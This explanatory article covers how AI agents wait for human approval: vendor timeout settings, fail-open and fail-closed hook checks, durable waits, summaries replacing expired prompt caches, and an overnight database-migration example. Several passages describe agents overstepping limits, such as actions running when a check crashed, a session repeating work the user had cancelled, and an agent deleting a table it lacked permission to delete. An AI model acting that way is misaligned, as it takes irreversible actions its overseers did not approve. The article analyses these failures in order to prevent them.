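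Other companies' approval gates vary just as much. HiveMQ, which makes messaging software, and Temporal, which makes software for long-running programs, each have a gate that waits five minutes. HiveMQ's then continues, while Temporal's example takes no action. Agno, a framework for building agents, can approve, skip or cancel the step, and Cloudflare's cloud service supports waits of days to years. Someone in a meeting could easily miss a five-minute deadline. They would then have to start the request again under Temporal's timeout action, whereas HiveMQ's would let the step go ahead without their answer.

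An approval request can also go unanswered because the program that should answer it fails. Developers can have Claude Code call their own program before each action to decide whether to allow it. If that program crashed, the check used to fail open, meaning the action ran anyway. Since 3 November, developers who use the kit have been able to make the check fail closed, which blocks the action.

### Waits that survive a restart

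An agent that keeps running while it waits for an answer ties up memory and connections, like any waiting program, and it loses the question if the machine restarts. For example, 1,000 agents that each use 500 megabytes of memory would together hold 500 gigabytes while they wait overnight for people to reply.

A durable wait avoids this by saving the state of the program, so that nothing needs to keep running.

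1. The agent stores the question under an identifier, together with its progress so far and the date on which the question expires.
2. The program stops and gives up its memory and connections.
3. When the person answers, a small program that handles replies uses the identifier to find the stored question and saves the answer with it.
4. That program starts the agent again from the saved state. The agent checks whether anything relevant has changed and then acts on the answer.

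If each of the 1,000 agents saves one megabyte, the overnight wait takes up one gigabyte of disk space. Waiting a week then uses almost no more computing resources than waiting a minute, so the reason for a deadline comes from the task rather than the computer. For example, the task may involve a disk that will be full on Friday.

Datasette Agent, an assistant for working with databases, uses a simple form of durable wait in which questions survive a server restart. According to gentic.news, a tool that asks a question runs again from the beginning instead of resuming where it stopped, and the system fills in the answers it has already stored. If the tool emailed customers before asking whether to publish a new version of the website, they would get a second email when the answer came. Developers should therefore put the question before any step with an effect outside the program, or make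 that step idempotent.

The saved state has to include refusals and cancellations as well as progress. In one of the faults that Anthropic fixed on 3 July, a background session stalled, restarted and repeated work that the user had cancelled. An agent with this fault could carry out a deletion that someone had stopped.

Long waits also cause a problem specific to language models. A provider can keep a processed copy of a conversation, called a prompt cache, for a while so that the model can continue without rereading it. If the person answers the next morning, the cache has usually expired, and the provider has to process the whole conversation again. Since 30 October, Anthropic has had Claude Code summarise conversations of 200,000 tokens or more (a token is a piece of a word) when a user leaves them idle in two of its applications. If the cache has expired by the time the user writes again,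 the model continues from the summary.

The summary saves work, but it may leave out the detail that made the agent ask. For example, the agent might notice on Tuesday that an accounting program still reads the old table, and ask whether to delete the table. If the summary records only the question, the agent may accept a careless yes on Wednesday that it would have questioned the day before. The agent can guard against this by saving the question with its reasons for asking and showing both to the person, so that neither the agent nor the person depends on the summary.

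Logins can expire during a long wait too. Since 7 July, Claude Code has warned users when their login is about to expire, because an expired login interrupts background sessions. An agent that resumes after a week should check its access before starting a step it might be unable to finish.

### A migration left overnight

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records into a new database design, which programmers call a migration. It has to choose between two schemas, or plans of the tables and columns. Schema A stores one delivery address for each customer, while schema B stores several in a separate table. Some customers have several addresses in the old table, so schema A would leave out some addresses. Copying the records takes three hours with A and four with B.

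At 6 p.m. the agent asks which schema to use and whether it may delete the old database table afterwards. The person has just left. She returns at 8 a.m., chooses schema B, and says the old table must stay until the accountants have finished with it. The table compares four ways the agent could respond to the silence.

| Timeout action | After 60 seconds | After the night |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | It chooses A and starts to copy | The copy is ready by about 9 p.m. and the old table is gone. The extra addresses survive only if there is a backup |
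| Hold | It does nothing | Nothing is lost. The copy with schema B will be ready at noon |
| Cancel | It ends the job and reports this | Nothing is lost, but the person has to start the job again |
| Continue only with reversible work | It begins to copy the records into new tables and leaves the old one alone | Copies with both schemas are ready by about 1 a.m., and the old table is intact |

The same four actions have different effects if the person was at her desk and needed two minutes to think. Proceeding wastes only a minute of copying, provided her late answer reaches the agent and stops it. If the software loses late answers, as Cursor's did, the agent keeps building A after she chooses B. Holding does no harm, because the agent starts as soon as she answers. Cancelling is now the most irritating of the four, because the job no longer exists when she answers.

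Holding is simple and safe, but it wastes the fourteen hours in which the agent could have prepared the migration. This complaint led to Anthropic's timer. Cancelling makes sense if the job has to run at night, when few customers use the shop. An answer at 8 a.m. would come too late, so it is better to ask again for the following night than to start copying during the busiest hours.

Continuing with reversible work saves most of the time that proceeding would save. In the morning, the agent deletes the copy with schema A and updates the other copy with customers' overnight changes. This takes seven hours of copying instead of four, and enough disk space for two extra copies. If space is short, the agent can copy only into the schema it thinks more likely and start again if it was wrong.

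A rough calculation shows why the agent may guess at the schema but not at the deletion. Let p be the probability that the agent guesses right, g the hours gained if it does, and c the hours lost if it doesn't. Proceeding saves time on average if

p · g > (1 − p) · c

which is the same as

p > c / (g + c)

If guessing the right schema saves four hours and a wrong guess takes half an hour to undo, the agent breaks even by being right about 11% of the time. Deleting the old table in the evening instead of the morning might save six minutes, while a wrong deletion could mean 100 hours of collecting the addresses again. The agent would then have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. These figures are invented, but the two thresholds would stay far apart even if the figures changed a lot. The calculation also leaves out whether the agent is entitled to decide. It had asked for permission to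 delete the table, and even a perfect guess wouldn't give it that permission.

The method depends on the agent correctly identifying which steps are reversible, and it can get this wrong. Copying records into new tables is easy to undo, but switching the live shop to them is much harder to undo because new orders then arrive in a form that the old program can't read. The shop can rely less on the agent's judgment by giving the agent a database login that can read the old table and create new ones, but can't change or delete the old one. When the person approves the deletion, the system can grant permission to delete that table only.

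The agent should also send the two questions separately. Suppose the person had chosen schema B and then gone to ask the accountants whether they still used the old table. If both questions had been in one dialog, Anthropic's timer of 1 July would have submitted her first answer after a minute and left the model to decide on the deletion.
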